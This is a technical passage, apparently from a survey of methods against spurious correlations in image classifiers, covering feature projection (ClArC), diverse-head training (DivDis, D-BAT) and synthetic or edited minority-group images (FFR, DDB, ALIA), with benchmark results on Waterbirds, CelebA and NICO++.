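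Two versions of ClArC move every image to the same position along the confounder's direction. If f is the feature vector of an image, v the direction scaled to length 1 and z a reference point, the new features are

h(f) = f − v(v·f) + v(v·z)

The two versions differ only in the reference point:

- Projective ClArC (P-ClArC) removes the confounder. Its reference point is the average of the images without it, here the landbirds on water. A waterbird on land that appears in use moves from (−2, 1) to (2, 1), the position of the waterbirds on water. In this setting the classifier needs no retraining, because both classes occur over water in the training data and it has already learned to tell them apart there.
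- Augmentative ClArC (A-ClArC) adds the confounder to every image. Its reference point is the average of the landbirds on land, so waterbirds on water move from (2, 1) to (−2, 1), which is where the missing group would be. The layers after this step need retraining, since the classifier would otherwise label all the shifted images as landbirds.

A-ClArC is thus a form of data augmentation that produces feature vectors instead of pictures. The calculation is the same sum that CRM uses: (−2, −1) − (2, −1) + (2, 1) = (−2, 1).

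Right Reason ClArC (RR-ClArC) leaves the features where they are and changes the training objective. It continues training the network with the loss

L = ordinary classification loss + λ × (v · ∇f output)²

The gradient ∇f output measures how the network's output changes with its features. Its product with v is large if a small shift along the confounder's direction changes the output a lot, so the penalty trains the network to ignore such shifts. The constant λ sets the penalty's strength. A developer can apply the penalty to only some classes, which is useful when a feature is a confounder for one class but a valid clue for another. P-ClArC and A-ClArC do not allow such class-specific correction. According to Delzer and Bender, RR-ClArC mostly outperformed the other two versions in its developers' tests.

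All three versions depend on an accurate direction. The simple example works because the background and the bird have separate coordinates, but in a real network their directions may overlap, especially if the network learned from few images. Projection then also damages the core feature. The choice of layer matters for the same reason, and finding a suitable one may take a lot of tuning. With P-ClArC, any retraining has to leave the layers before the projection unchanged. Otherwise the network could encode the background in a new direction that the projection does not remove.

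### Why perfect correlation leaves the core feature undetermined

CRM and ClArC both rely on the landbirds on water. If these are absent too, only landbirds on land and waterbirds on water remain, and any weighted sum of the two has the form

α[1,0,1,0] + β[0,1,0,1] = [α, β, α, β]

To equal [1,0,0,1], the first digit requires α = 1 and the third requires α = 0, so there is no solution.

Mahajan and colleagues proved that energies can fit every training group exactly and still be wrong for any group outside the affine hull. For example, adding any function g(x) of the image to the energy for "waterbird" and subtracting it from the energy for "water" leaves the total for a waterbird on water unchanged, so the energies fit the training data equally well. But the total for a waterbird on land changes by g(x), which could be anything.

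Examples of landbirds on water would rule this out. Their total includes the energy for "water", which is now lower by g(x), so the energy for "landbird" would have to rise by g(x). The energy for "land" would then have to fall by g(x) to keep the total for landbirds on land correct. For a waterbird on land, the two changes cancel, and the prediction is unaffected.

With more classes and backgrounds, the same argument works if any training group can be reached from any other through a series of training groups, each sharing a class or a background with the next. In NICO++, 65 well-chosen groups out of 360 would be enough to connect all the classes and backgrounds. If two classes are perfectly correlated with two backgrounds, the two remaining groups share neither a class nor a background, so they are not connected.

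ClArC fails at its first step because neither class has images with both backgrounds. Comparing the two classes instead would give the direction (−2, −1) − (2, 1) = (−4, −2). Removing this direction moves both groups to the same point, so a classifier can no longer distinguish the classes.

No method that uses only these images and labels can determine whether a classifier should rely on the bird or the background, because classifiers of either kind fit them equally well. The two would also make the same predictions on new images from the same source, so collecting more of those would not help. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) gives the example of a training set in which all cows stand on grass and all camels on sand. A single labeled picture of a cow in the desert could show that the label depends on the animal rather than the background.

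### Unlabeled images as outside information

Images that combine the features in new ways may be available without labels. For example, a hospital that plans to use a classifier has images of its own patients long before they have all been diagnosed, and some of these may show new combinations. Lee and colleagues use such unlabeled images in a method called DivDis, which trains one network with two or more output layers, called heads, that share the same features. Every head must predict the training labels correctly, but the heads' predictions on the unlabeled images must be statistically independent of each other.

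DivDis minimizes the mutual information between the heads' predictions on the unlabeled images, which measures how much one prediction reveals about the other. If both heads rely on the background, each prediction determines the other and the mutual information is high. It is equally high if one head always reverses the other's answers. Maximizing disagreement instead would favor this reversal, even though both heads use the same feature. If one head relies on the background and the other on the bird, and the unlabeled images contain all four groups equally often, the mutual information is zero. Another term discourages a head from giving the same answer for every unlabeled image.

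This produces different candidates but does not show which one is right. To choose, Lee and colleagues ask a person to label a few of the unlabeled images on which the heads disagree most, then keep the head that gets the most right. They normally used 16 labels, though one was enough in one experiment. A person can also compare heatmaps of the image regions that influence each head and choose the head that responds to the right object. This needs no additional labels, but the person must know what the right object is.

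DivDis reached a worst-group accuracy of 82.4% on a version of Waterbirds with both minority groups removed from the training data, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary ensemble of two models. It used the original validation images without their labels. Letting the ordinary ensemble use extra labels to choose between its members raised its accuracy only to 36.0%, presumably because both members relied on the background. With four labeled images, DivDis also did better than DFR and a version of ERM, which train on the labels and had 128 each.

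The case for DivDis is weaker when the training data includes examples that break the spurious correlation. On the original CelebA data, its worst-group accuracy was 55.0%, compared with 81.1% for Just Train Twice when group labels were available for tuning.

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, train separate models one after the other. The first model trains normally. The second has to fit the same labels, with a penalty for agreeing with the first on unlabeled images. For two classes the penalty on each image is

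A = −log(p₁(0)·p₂(1) + p₁(1)·p₂(0))

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two models give to classes 0 and 1. If both give 90% to "waterbird", the penalty is −log 0.18, or about 1.7. If the second gives 90% to "landbird" instead, it is −log 0.82, or about 0.2.

Pagliardini and colleagues proved that this works in a simplified case with two binary features that both predict the training label perfectly. If the first model uses only one feature and the unlabeled data contain only feature combinations absent from training, the best second model uses only the other feature.

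One experiment tested D-BAT on handwritten digits in which each digit had its own color. ERM learned the colors and classified 12.3% of randomly colored test digits correctly, close to the 10% expected from guessing. The better of the two models trained with D-BAT reached 90.2%. This model was selected by validation accuracy, which can distinguish the two only if the validation images break the correlation, so some labeled images that break it are still necessary.

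The unlabeled images can show classes other than the ones of interest. In a variant with the digits 0 to 4 as classes, Pagliardini and colleagues used randomly colored digits from 5 to 9 as unlabeled data, and accuracy rose from 27.1% to 90.1%. Images from other classes helped less when the task was to tell cars from trucks and the confounder was a handwritten digit. Accuracy rose from 50.0% to 73.3% with unlabeled pictures of cars and trucks, but only to 58.0% with pictures of other objects such as frogs and cats.

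Badly chosen unlabeled images can also introduce a new shortcut. If they came from a different camera, for example, the second model could learn to tell the cameras apart, copy the first model's predictions on the training images and reverse them on the unlabeled ones. It would satisfy both parts of the objective without learning anything about the birds.

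## Sampling the missing group from a text-to-image model

A text-to-image model can also supply outside information, since it may be able to generate waterbirds on land for someone who has no photographs of them. The simplest method is to prompt the model with a description of the missing group. Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer (2023), in *From Fake to Real*, filled in the template "a photo of {confounder} {class}" for each group. Each image takes its label from its prompt, so nobody has to annotate it.

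In principle, this works even when the correlation is perfect, because the person writing the prompts specifies the bird and the background separately and labels each image by the bird. That person has to know what the confounder is.

### Filling the gaps or adding a balanced set

There are two common ways to combine the generated images with the real ones. Uniform balancing generates just enough images to bring every group up to the size of the largest. For the original Waterbirds training set, that means 9,197 generated images, almost twice the 4,795 real ones. Additive balancing adds the same number of generated images to every group, including groups with plenty of real ones.

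Suppose the correlation is perfect, with 500 real images in each majority group, and the developer can generate 1,000 more:

| Group | Real | Generated, uniform | Generated, additive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird, land | 500 | 0 | 250 |
| Landbird, water | 0 | 500 | 250 |
| Waterbird, land | 0 | 500 | 250 |
| Waterbird, water | 500 | 0 | 250 |

Uniform balancing gives four groups of 500 images and a correlation of zero between bird and background. With additive balancing, 1,500 of the 2,000 images (75%) still follow the correlation, and the correlation coefficient is 0.5. Judged by these numbers alone, uniform balancing solves the problem and additive balancing only reduces it.

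### A new shortcut

The numbers don't include a third variable, the image's source (real or generated). With uniform balancing, all real images show waterbirds over water or landbirds over land, and all generated images show the opposite pairings. Neither background nor source predicts the label alone, but together they predict all 2,000 labels without any information about the bird.

After training, the classifier is used only on real images. If it had learned this rule, it would therefore predict "waterbird" over water and "landbird" over land, as it would have without the added images.

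To use the rule, a network has to distinguish real images from generated ones. Diffusion models leave statistical traces in their output that a network can detect, and people can see some of the errors too. Qraitem and colleagues found classifiers that responded to a generated dog's paw with three toes instead of four.

Additive balancing allows a different shortcut. The background still predicts every label among the real images, although it does not predict the label among the generated ones, so a network can fit all 2,000 images by using the background in real images and the bird in generated ones.

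Qraitem and colleagues proved that adding generated images can never remove the problem. Let Y be the class, B the confounder and G the source, real or generated. Suppose that in the real data one class has more images with confounder value b than with b′, while another class has more with b′ than with b. Then, however many generated images someone adds to whichever groups,

P(Y | B, G) ≠ P(Y)

so background and source together always carry some information about the class.

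The proof is a matter of counting. Let M be the number of real landbirds on land and N the number on water, with M > N. Let M′ and N′ be the same counts for real waterbirds, with N′ > M′. T and T′ are the total numbers of landbirds and waterbirds, including generated ones. If background and source carried no information about the class, real images on land would make up the same share of both classes, and so would real images on water:

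M/T = M′/T′ and N/T = N′/T′

Generated images change only T and T′. Dividing the first equation by the second cancels both and leaves M/N = M′/N′. The two equations can't both hold, because M/N is greater than 1 and M′/N′ is less than 1. When the correlation is perfect, the first equation fails on its own, because it becomes 500/T = 0.

Adding images does not change the real ones, so anyone who picks the real photographs out of the combined dataset gets back the original dataset and its correlation. This argument holds whenever the real data has some correlation, so it also covers the earlier training set with 250 landbirds on land, 250 on water and no waterbirds on land, even though that set does not meet the theorem's condition.

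The theorem does not show that a network will use background and source together. A rule that combines them may be harder to learn than one that depends on the background alone, and experiments are needed to determine whether it is, and by how much.

### From Fake to Real

Qraitem and colleagues' remedy, From Fake to Real (FFR), uses generated and real images in separate stages. The first stage trains a network on generated images only, with the same number in every group. The second stage fine-tunes it on the real images. Because all the images in a stage come from one source, their source can't help the network predict the label.

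The FFR experiments used three datasets. In CelebA-HQ, a high-resolution version of part of CelebA, the class was smiling and the confounder was sex. In UTKFace, a collection of face photographs, the class was sex and the confounder was age. The third was SpuCo Animals. Minority images were removed until the aligned share reached 90%, 95%, 97%, 99% or 99.9%, though the 90% level was not used for SpuCo Animals. All three methods used the same number of images from Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open text-to-image model from 2022.

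The table shows accuracy in percent on SpuCo Animals, averaged over the bias levels:

| Training | Worst group | Average group |
|---|---|---|
| Real images only | 30.6 | 68.1 |
| Generated images only | 51.2 | 77.0 |
| Mixed, additive balancing | 48.9 | 76.8 |
| Mixed, uniform balancing | 59.5 | 75.6 |
| Real first, then generated | 59.6 | 82.8 |
| Generated first, then real (FFR) | 72.6 | 83.4 |

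Compared with real images alone, additive balancing raised worst-group accuracy by 18 points and uniform balancing almost doubled it, so the networks can't have relied entirely on the new shortcut, though they seem to have used it to some extent. With uniform balancing, worst-group accuracy was only 68.7% even on generated test images, compared with 89.2% for FFR. In a two-dimensional plot of the networks' features, real and generated images formed separate clusters after mixed training and lay closer together after FFR.

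Training on real images first and synthetic images second also keeps the two sources separate, yet it did no better in the worst group than uniform balancing. Avoiding the shortcut therefore can't fully explain FFR's advantage. Part of that advantage must come from finishing on real images, which resemble the test images.

On CelebA-HQ, worst-group accuracy was 58.9% without generated images and 82.3% with FFR. Pretraining on generated images with the same bias as the real ones gave 69.6%, so nearly half of the improvement came from pretraining on additional images of faces and the rest from balancing them. Leaving the person's sex out of the prompt gave 77.6%, which suggests that knowing the confounder adds about 5 points here.

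FFR also kept its lead when Qraitem and colleagues degraded the generated images with blur, noise and pixelation. On UTKFace, FFR's worst-group accuracy fell from 56.2% to 50.6%, while uniform balancing's fell from 36.5% to 29.5%.

### Other tests of mixing

Basu, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Diffusion-Generated Synthetic Images for Fair Image Classification*, compared mixing with a two-stage method on the usual versions of three datasets, where minority groups are small but present. Fine-tuning the generator on each dataset brought their generated images closer to the real ones, but mixing still barely changed worst-group accuracy on CelebA hair color. It was 48.3% with a balanced generated set added and 46.7% with the groups equalized, compared with 47.8% for ERM. The two-stage method reached 84.1%. On Waterbirds, the best mixture reached 79.1% and the two-stage method 88.1%.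 On UTKFace, the difference was about one point.

A medical experiment found a similar difference with much less real data. In *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection*, Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to detect COVID-19 in chest CT scans. They scored the classifiers in subgroups defined by sex and age, using the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect classifier and about 0 for guessing. The score in the worst subgroup was 0.16 after training on a mix of 500 real images and 40,000 generated ones, and 0.52 after pretraining on the same 40,000 and then fine-tuning on 585 real images.

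Ibrahim and colleagues attribute this to the mixing ratio rather than to a shortcut, because 80 generated images for every real one left the real images with too little influence on training. When they mixed in 40,000 real images instead of 500, the result rose to 0.31, better than the 0.17 from the full real training set alone. The experiment supports training in sequence, but it doesn't show that a generator can replace a missing group, because the subgroups were small rather than absent and the generator had learned from another 62,829 real images that the classifiers never saw.

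Another way to avoid the shortcut is to use no real images. *Resampled Datasets Are Not Enough* (2024) studied gender bias in models trained on photographs that a generator had partly repainted. It proposes that if repainted images are added only to balance the groups, a model can associate the traces of repainting with the minority groups. If every training image is repainted, the traces are equally common in all groups and are not predictive. Models trained this way made nearly the same gender predictions as before when a generator repainted a body part in the test photographs. The drawback is that the model never trains on an untouched photograph, and on SpuCo Animals, training on generated images alone scored 21 points lower than FFR.

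### Fine-tuning when the correlation is perfect

Qraitem and colleagues did not test FFR at 100% correlation. At 99.9%, one real image in 1,000 still breaks the correlation. They acknowledge that the network may relearn the bias in the second stage and suggest using GroupDRO or resampling there. Doing so added about 3 points on average, but neither method can help if the real data have no minority images.

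The earlier model with two coordinates shows how the shortcut could return. A waterbird on water is at (2, 1), a landbird on land at (−2, −1) and a waterbird on land at (−2, 1). Suppose the first stage works perfectly and gives the last layer a weight of 0 for the background and a positive weight s for the bird, with a positive score meaning "waterbird". Fine-tuning on the two majority groups moves the weights in the direction (2, 1), so the weight of the background grows twice as fast as that of the bird. After a change of t × (2, 1), the weights are (2t, s + t), and the score of a waterbird on land is

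−2 × 2t + (s + t) = s − 3t

This becomes negative when t exceeds s/3, and the classifier then misclassifies waterbirds on land. It still classifies every real training image correctly, so these errors don't show up in training accuracy.

This happens more slowly when the classifier is already confident on real images, because a small loss produces small updates. With the usual logistic loss and a step size of 0.1, it takes 6 steps if s is 0.5 but nearly 6,000 if s is 3. Realistic generated images, a low learning rate and a short second stage therefore all give some protection.

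Qraitem and colleagues chose the learning rate separately for each dataset and bias level, using validation data with at least 10 images from every group. If the validation data also lacks the minority groups, the learning rate with the best validation accuracy could be one that restores the shortcut.

Basu and colleagues reran FFR at 99.9%, along with a version that fine-tunes only the last layer on the real images. The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent. The class in CelebA was hair color.

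| Method at 99.9% | Waterbirds | CelebA | UTKFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 29.0 | 31.7 | 31.0 |
| GroupDRO | 23.5 | 27.2 | 30.5 |
| FFR | 57.3 | 22.8 | 55.0 |
| Plain prompts, last layer only | 69.9 | 77.1 | 67.8 |
| Fine-tuned generators, last layer only | 84.2 | 81.8 | 60.5 |

FFR did worse than ERM on CelebA, whereas Qraitem and colleagues found it stable on CelebA-HQ up to the same level of bias. The two tasks differ, and Basu and colleagues may have tuned FFR less closely to each level of bias, so it is hard to say which result is more typical. The fourth row does not isolate the effect of freezing the earlier layers, because that method also filtered the generated images and added a loss term that pulls images of the same class together in feature space.

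Freezing the earlier layers doesn't rule out relearning, since the calculation above concerns only the last layer. Fine-tuning the last layer on real images lowered worst-group accuracy from 68.0% to 62.0% on the usual version of UTKFace, but raised it from 65.4% to 74.6% on Waterbirds.

The generators in the last row of the table had learned the look of each dataset from its majority groups. To make waterbirds on land, Basu and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on small clusters of similar images of waterbirds on water, then prompted it for a land background. This needs no real images of the missing group, so it would also be possible at 100% correlation. Removing the remaining exceptions, 1 in 1,000, would probably change the training little, but Basu and colleagues did not test the 100% case either.

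A generator could also make the balanced set that DFR needs, so that the final stage uses no real images. *SAGE* (Luo, Zhao and Liu, 2026) did this without group labels. It sorted the images of each class into clusters, fine-tuned Stable Diffusion with a new word for each cluster and generated extra images, mostly for small clusters. It trained a network on the real and generated images together, then retrained the network's last layer on an equal number of generated images from each cluster. Worst-group accuracy was 89.5% on Waterbirds and 85.7% on CelebA, compared with 73.2% and 44.6% for ERM.

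Mixing does less harm here because the images that determine the last layer all come from the generator, so their source can't help predict the class. But these datasets had real examples of every group. If the training set has no waterbirds on land, the waterbird class has no cluster for that group, and the method can't learn a word for it. Someone could try combining "waterbird" with a word learned from landbirds on land, but that requires knowing which groups are missing.

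### A benchmark with empty groups

NICO++ can be used to test methods on groups that have no training images. Yang and colleagues removed from the training data every combination of class and background with fewer than 75 images, and kept those images for validation and testing. But the correlation between class and background is far from perfect, because each class still appears with other backgrounds.

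Askari-Hemmat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2023), in *Feedback-guided Data Synthesis for Imbalanced Classification*, applied uniform balancing to this dataset. The largest group had 811 images, so they generated about 229,000 images to bring all 360 groups to that size. With plain prompts, worst-group accuracy was 32.7%, compared with 35.0% for ERM. Liang, Tureci and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Generative Models for Contextual Debiasing*, repeated the test with Stable Diffusion 2 and got 33.5%. No group has more than about 50 test images, so a single image changes a group's accuracy by at least 2 points and these differences mean little. Still, adding nearly four generated images for every real one produced no visible improvement.

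The content of the images made a large difference. Askari-Hemmat and colleagues also gave the generator a real photograph of the same class as a reference, because an empty group has no photographs of its own. At each step of generation, they then steered the image toward one that an existing classifier found difficult, using the direction

∇ log p(x) + γ ∇ log p(y | x) + ω ∇ H(f(x))

The first term keeps the image x realistic and the second makes it fit the prompt y. H is the entropy of the classifier's prediction f(x), which is high when the classifier is uncertain. γ and ω set the strength of the last two terms. If ω is too large, the image may no longer show the right class. With the same number of images as before, worst-group accuracy rose to 49.2%. Steering by the classifier's loss instead of its entropy gave 45.6%.

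Liang and colleagues also reached 49.2%, without feedback from a classifier, by fine-tuning the generator on individual training images and changing only the background. In both cases the generated images took some of their appearance from real photographs. Liang and colleagues plotted real and generated images of everyday objects for another dataset, and the images generated from plain prompts lay much farther from the real images than those generated by their method.

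Both methods gained 14 points even though they mixed real and generated images. This is consistent with the results for FFR because the real images in NICO++ already show each class against several backgrounds, so a network that used the background whenever an image was real would make many training errors.

### More realistic generators

The experiments above that name a version of Stable Diffusion used 1.4, 2 or 2.1, all from 2022. A more realistic generator would make the source of an image harder to detect. If the network couldn't detect the source at all, it couldn't use the shortcut, although the theorem would still hold.

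More recent work suggests that this has not yet been achieved. In *Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains* (2026), classifiers had 11% to 45% higher recall on generated images than on matched real ones, where recall is the share of a class's images that the classifier recognizes. The generated images tended to show simple, typical examples of each class, so they are easier to tell from real photographs, and a group filled with them may have few of the difficult cases that occur in real use.

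## Editing real examples so that one feature changes

A generator can also edit part of a real photograph. If the training set has no waterbirds on land, a developer can take a photograph of a waterbird on water, replace the water with land, and keep the label. The developer can also take a photograph of a landbird on land, replace the bird with a waterbird, and change the label to "waterbird". Both edits are possible even when the correlation is perfect, because each starts with a photograph from a majority group.

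If the editing model is meant to replace the background behind a waterbird but leaves it unchanged, the result is one more waterbird on water, which has the right label but adds nothing. If it is meant to replace a landbird with a waterbird but leaves the bird unchanged, the result is a landbird on land labeled "waterbird", and training on it does harm. Replacing the background also keeps the real bird, so the core feature doesn't depend on how well the generator draws waterbirds. Replacing the bird has the advantage of putting waterbirds in front of the same backgrounds that the classifier associates with landbirds.

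### What an edit preserves

A prompt can specify a duck in a forest, but it leaves the pose, camera angle, lighting and image quality largely to the generator. An edited photograph keeps most of these from the original.

Seo, Park and colleagues (2026), in *BiasEdit*, compared generating fresh images with editing real ones on four training sets where the confounder was perfectly correlated with the label. The confounder was color for handwritten digits, sex for young and old faces, fur color for dogs and cats, and background for Waterbirds. To make fresh images, they captioned each real image, changed the caption and gave it to a text-to-image model. To make edits, they gave an editing model the real image and a short instruction. The table shows the mean of the accuracy on test images that follow the correlation and the accuracy on test images that break it, so a classifier that used only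 the confounder would score 50%.

| Training images | Digits | Faces | Dogs and cats | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real only | 50.3 | 68.6 | 58.7 | 58.4 |
| Real and freshly generated | 69.1 | 62.0 | 61.8 | 62.0 |
| Real and edited, confounder changed | 94.4 | 78.9 | 73.4 | 66.9 |
| Real and edited, object changed | 63.1 | 75.5 | 69.0 | 72.0 |
| Real and edited, both kinds | 94.0 | 80.7 | 78.0 | 74.9 |

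Adding newly generated images lowered accuracy on faces by almost 7 points, while adding edited images raised it by 12. The comparison is imperfect because the two sets of images came from different models. The gain from editing does not come from having more data, since accuracy was still 74.1% when Seo and colleagues cut the combined Waterbirds set back to its original size.

Neither direction is better on every dataset. Recoloring a digit is much easier than turning a 3 into a 7 in the same handwriting, which probably explains the large gap in the first column. On Waterbirds, changing the bird worked better than changing the background, possibly because an editing model told to replace the background may also alter a small bird.

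Dunlap, Umino and colleagues (2023), in *Diversify Your Vision Datasets with Automatic Diffusion-Based Augmentation*, found a similar difference in a task with 200 bird species and about 5,000 training images. Accuracy rose as they added up to 1,000 edited images, then fell as they added more. When they instead added images generated from text alone, accuracy began to fall almost immediately.

Edited images still carry traces of the generator, so a network could use the source of an image as a shortcut here too.

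### Replacing the bird

Diffusion Driven Balancing (DDB) keeps the background and changes the object. Yazdan Parast, Azam and Akhtar (2025), in *Leveraging Text-to-Image Generation for Handling Spurious Correlation*, describe the method, which also appeared at the computer vision conference ICCV as *DDB Diffusion Driven Balancing to Address Spurious Correlations* (2025). It has six steps:

1. Learn a new word for each class. The prompt is "A photo of a [new word] bird", and training adjusts the vector that stands for the word until a frozen copy of Stable Diffusion 2 predicts the noise in a few sample images of the class as well as possible.
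2. In each class, choose the images on which an ERM classifier has the lowest loss. Most of them follow the correlation.
3. Find the object. A segmentation model called LangSAM takes a name such as "bird" and returns a mask M, which is 1 on the bird and 0 elsewhere.
4. Add noise inside the mask only, then remove it with the other class's word in the prompt.
5. Discard edits that seem to have failed.
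6. Retrain the ERM classifier on the real images and the remaining edits, with extra weight on the edits.

The noise in step 4 follows the equation

z_t = (1 − M) ⊙ z₀ + M ⊙ (√ᾱ_t · z₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε)

where z₀ is the compressed form of the image in which Stable Diffusion works, ε is random noise and ⊙ multiplies position by position. The number ᾱ_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step t increases. Outside the mask, the image stays at z₀ throughout. Inside, the landbird gradually turns into noise, and the model then draws a waterbird in its place.

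Step 5 puts two questions to the ERM classifier. One is whether the probability of the old class has dropped below that class's average. If real landbirds average 97% and an edited image still scores 98%, the image probably still shows a landbird, and the method discards it. The other is whether the repainted region is responsible for the change. Its attribution score is

ρ = Σ_k (x′_k − x_k) × ∫₀¹ ∂f_new(x + α(x′ − x))/∂x_k dα

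where x is the original image, x′ the edited one, f_new the classifier's score for the new class, and k runs over the pixels in the mask. Summed over the whole image, these terms equal the total rise in f_new. Summing over the mask alone counts only the part of the rise that comes from the new bird. The method keeps an edit if ρ exceeds a threshold.

DDB raised worst-group accuracy from 74.6% to 93.0% on Waterbirds and from 42.2% to 85.8% on CelebA hair color. Without pruning, it reached 91.3% and 81.7%. In a later comparison, *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (Yadav, Sharma and Yadav, 2026) reports only 88.4% for DDB on Waterbirds, so its exact accuracy there is uncertain.

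Both training sets had real minority images, and DDB uses such images in more places than its description suggests. Yazdan Parast and colleagues used 20 to 40 minority images to learn the word for each class. They took these images either from the validation set, using group labels, or from training images with a high loss. They also used worst-group accuracy on validation images to choose how many images to edit and how much weight to give the edits.

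Masking, repainting and retraining still work when a group is absent. Choosing images by their loss is unnecessary when the correlation is perfect, because every image follows it. The developer would have to learn the new word from majority images or do without it. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 88.9% without a learned word, so omitting it looks tolerable.

Pruning is the step most likely to fail. If the classifier relies entirely on the background, a perfect edit from landbird to waterbird barely changes its output, because the edit leaves the background alone. ρ is then close to zero, and the method discards its best images. Pruning therefore needs a classifier that already responds to the bird to some extent. Networks trained under perfect correlation often do, but this isn't guaranteed.

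One of DDB's tests comes close to the case of an absent group. It used the version of MetaShift with shelves in the test images, where all 611 cats and 512 dogs in the training set fit the spurious pattern. DDB raised worst-group accuracy from 67.0% to 81.2%, but Yazdan Parast and colleagues again tuned the method on validation images, using 81 with the same shelves as the test. The test also contains no cats beside bikes, so it doesn't measure accuracy on them.

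### Replacing the background

Yadav and colleagues keep the bird in each Waterbirds training image and generate four variants with new backgrounds: an ocean, a lake, a mountain landscape and a forest floor. An object detector, Grounding DINO, draws a box around the bird, and the Segment Anything Model turns the box into a precise mask. The researchers invert the mask so that the diffusion model FLUX.1-Fill, prompted for each background, repaints everything except the bird. They then paste the original bird back over the result, with slightly blurred edges, and discard any variant in which the detector can no longer find the bird.

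Half of the new backgrounds are water and half are land, so the variants weaken the correlation even though nobody targets a particular group. If we group each variant by its new background, the number of waterbirds on land rises from 56 to 2,204, and the correlation coefficient falls from 0.87 to about 0.15.

The variants could simply go into the training set with their labels. Yadav and colleagues first use them without labels, in a contrastive stage that trains the network to give similar internal features to two variants of the same bird. For variants u and v the loss is

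−log [ exp(sim(z_u, z_v)/τ) / Σ_n exp(sim(z_u, z_n)/τ) ]

where z stands for the features, sim is their cosine similarity, τ is 0.2, and n runs over all the other images in the batch. The loss is small when the network can pick out v as the partner of u. The two share a bird but not a background, so features that describe the background don't help.

The network then learns the classes in six passes through the data. The first two weight all groups equally and the rest use GroupDRO. Learning rates are lower in the early layers, which protects what they learned in the contrastive stage. The table shows the results on Waterbirds when Yadav and colleagues left out one component at a time.

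| Version | Worst-group accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Full method | 92.5 |
| No contrastive stage | 89.6 |
| GroupDRO from the start | 87.7 |
| Same learning rate in all layers | 85.8 |
| ERM on the real images | 70.8 |

The details of fine-tuning matter more than the contrastive stage, which is the new idea. In the same comparison, GroupDRO scores 91.6% without any generated images. The new backgrounds therefore add little when 56 real waterbirds on land and full group labels are available.

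The generated variants could add much more if the 56 real training images of waterbirds on land were missing. Segmentation, repainting and the contrastive stage need no minority examples. GroupDRO would also run, because the prompts supply group labels for the variants and about 2,000 of them would show waterbirds on land. It would then compute that group's loss entirely from images with generated backgrounds. Validation still depends on real minority images, because Yadav and colleagues use group labels there and the standard validation set has 133 waterbirds on land. They did not test the method on Waterbirds with the minority groups removed. On the same version of MetaShift that DDB used, worst-group accuracy rose from 61.3% to 81.7%.

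### Where masks fail

Waterbirds is an unusually easy case for these methods. The dataset was made by pasting birds onto scenery, so repainting the background behind a mask closely repeats that process. Exact masks are also available, and *Visual Data Diagnosis and Debiasing with Concept Graphs* (2024) uses them to place the birds on generated backgrounds without a segmentation model.

Hair color is harder to edit. To turn a dark-haired man into a blond one, DDB needs a mask of the hair, but LangSAM often included the face in the mask, so Stable Diffusion repainted the face too. Many people without blond hair are bald or wear hats, which leaves nothing to recolor. Pruning removed 7,439 of about 12,000 edited images in this class.

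Yazdan Parast and colleagues worked around the face problem, but their method needs minority examples. They learned the word for each class from minority images, so that if the model repaints the face too, the new face still belongs to the intended group. For people without blond hair, for example, they learned the word from women, and the repainted faces were women's. If the training set has no blond men, the word for "blond" can only be learned from blond women, and editing a dark-haired man with a mask that covers his face would turn him into a blond woman. The new image would be correctly labeled, but it would belong to the majority group, and the training set would still have no blond men.

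In other datasets, no mask could separate the two features. In Follicles, the layers of cells and the size are both features of the same follicle. Enlarging the follicle enlarges its cells, and adding a layer of cells is likely to make the follicle bigger. In Camelyon17, the hospital's stain colors every pixel of the tissue, including the cells that show whether there is cancer. Repainting the area around those cells would leave the old stain on them. Changing the color of the whole image would be more suitable, provided that it left the shapes of the cells intact.

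### Editing by instruction

Some editing models need only an image and a text prompt, without a mask to mark which pixels to change. Dunlap, Umino and colleagues used two such models, both based on Stable Diffusion, in a method called ALIA. Their Waterbirds training set contained only 874 landbirds on land and 265 waterbirds on water. The 600 validation images had no minority examples either.

ALIA also generates its own descriptions of the backgrounds. A captioning model describes each training image, and GPT-4 condenses 200 of the captions into fewer than ten settings that don't mention the type of bird. For Waterbirds, these included a bamboo forest, a tree stump in the woods and a lake with mountains. ALIA pools the captions of both classes, so it can use the forest from the landbird images as a background for waterbirds. The outside information is the instruction to ignore the type of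 bird, which implies that everything else may change.

Two filters then remove bad edits. The first uses CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a text, to check that the image still shows a bird. The second uses a classifier trained on the original images. It sets a threshold for each class, equal to the classifier's average confidence on training images, and discards an edit if the confidence in the predicted class reaches that class's threshold. Supposedly, a confident correct prediction means the edit changed too little, and a confident wrong prediction means it damaged the bird.

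The second inference is unsafe when the correlation is perfect. A classifier that relies on the background will confidently label an intact waterbird in a forest as a landbird, so the filter discards the image as damaged, even though the training set lacks images of this kind. Filtering made little difference on Waterbirds. The average of the two class accuracies was 70.2% without the filters and 71.4% with them, a difference within the statistical uncertainty.

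This was about 7 points better than other kinds of augmentation, though adding real minority images worked even better. When Dunlap and colleagues replaced the automatic descriptions with a single handwritten prompt, "in nature", accuracy was 63.6%. That prompt doesn't specify land or water, so the comparison mainly shows that the instructions have to include the confounder's values.

In a later, less favorable test, *Advancing Fine-Grained Classification by Structure and Subject Preserving Augmentation* (2024) applied ALIA to photographs of Airbus and Boeing aircraft with biased backgrounds. Accuracy was 84.9% on images that matched the training data but 25.1% on those that did not, apparently because the edits changed the backgrounds too little. A version of the paper's own method, which makes larger changes, reached 41.5% on the mismatched images and 81.9% on the others. ALIA cannot detect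 and correct this kind of failure, so *Controlled Training Data Generation with Diffusion Models* (2024) calls it open-loop, unlike methods that use the classifier's response to steer the edits.

### Finding the confounder first

BiasEdit starts by identifying what to change. A vision-language model lists keywords for every training image, such as "water", "beak" or "branch". For each class, the method keeps the keywords that make the class more likely and selects the one with the highest mutual information, which is

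MI = H(class) − H(class | keyword)

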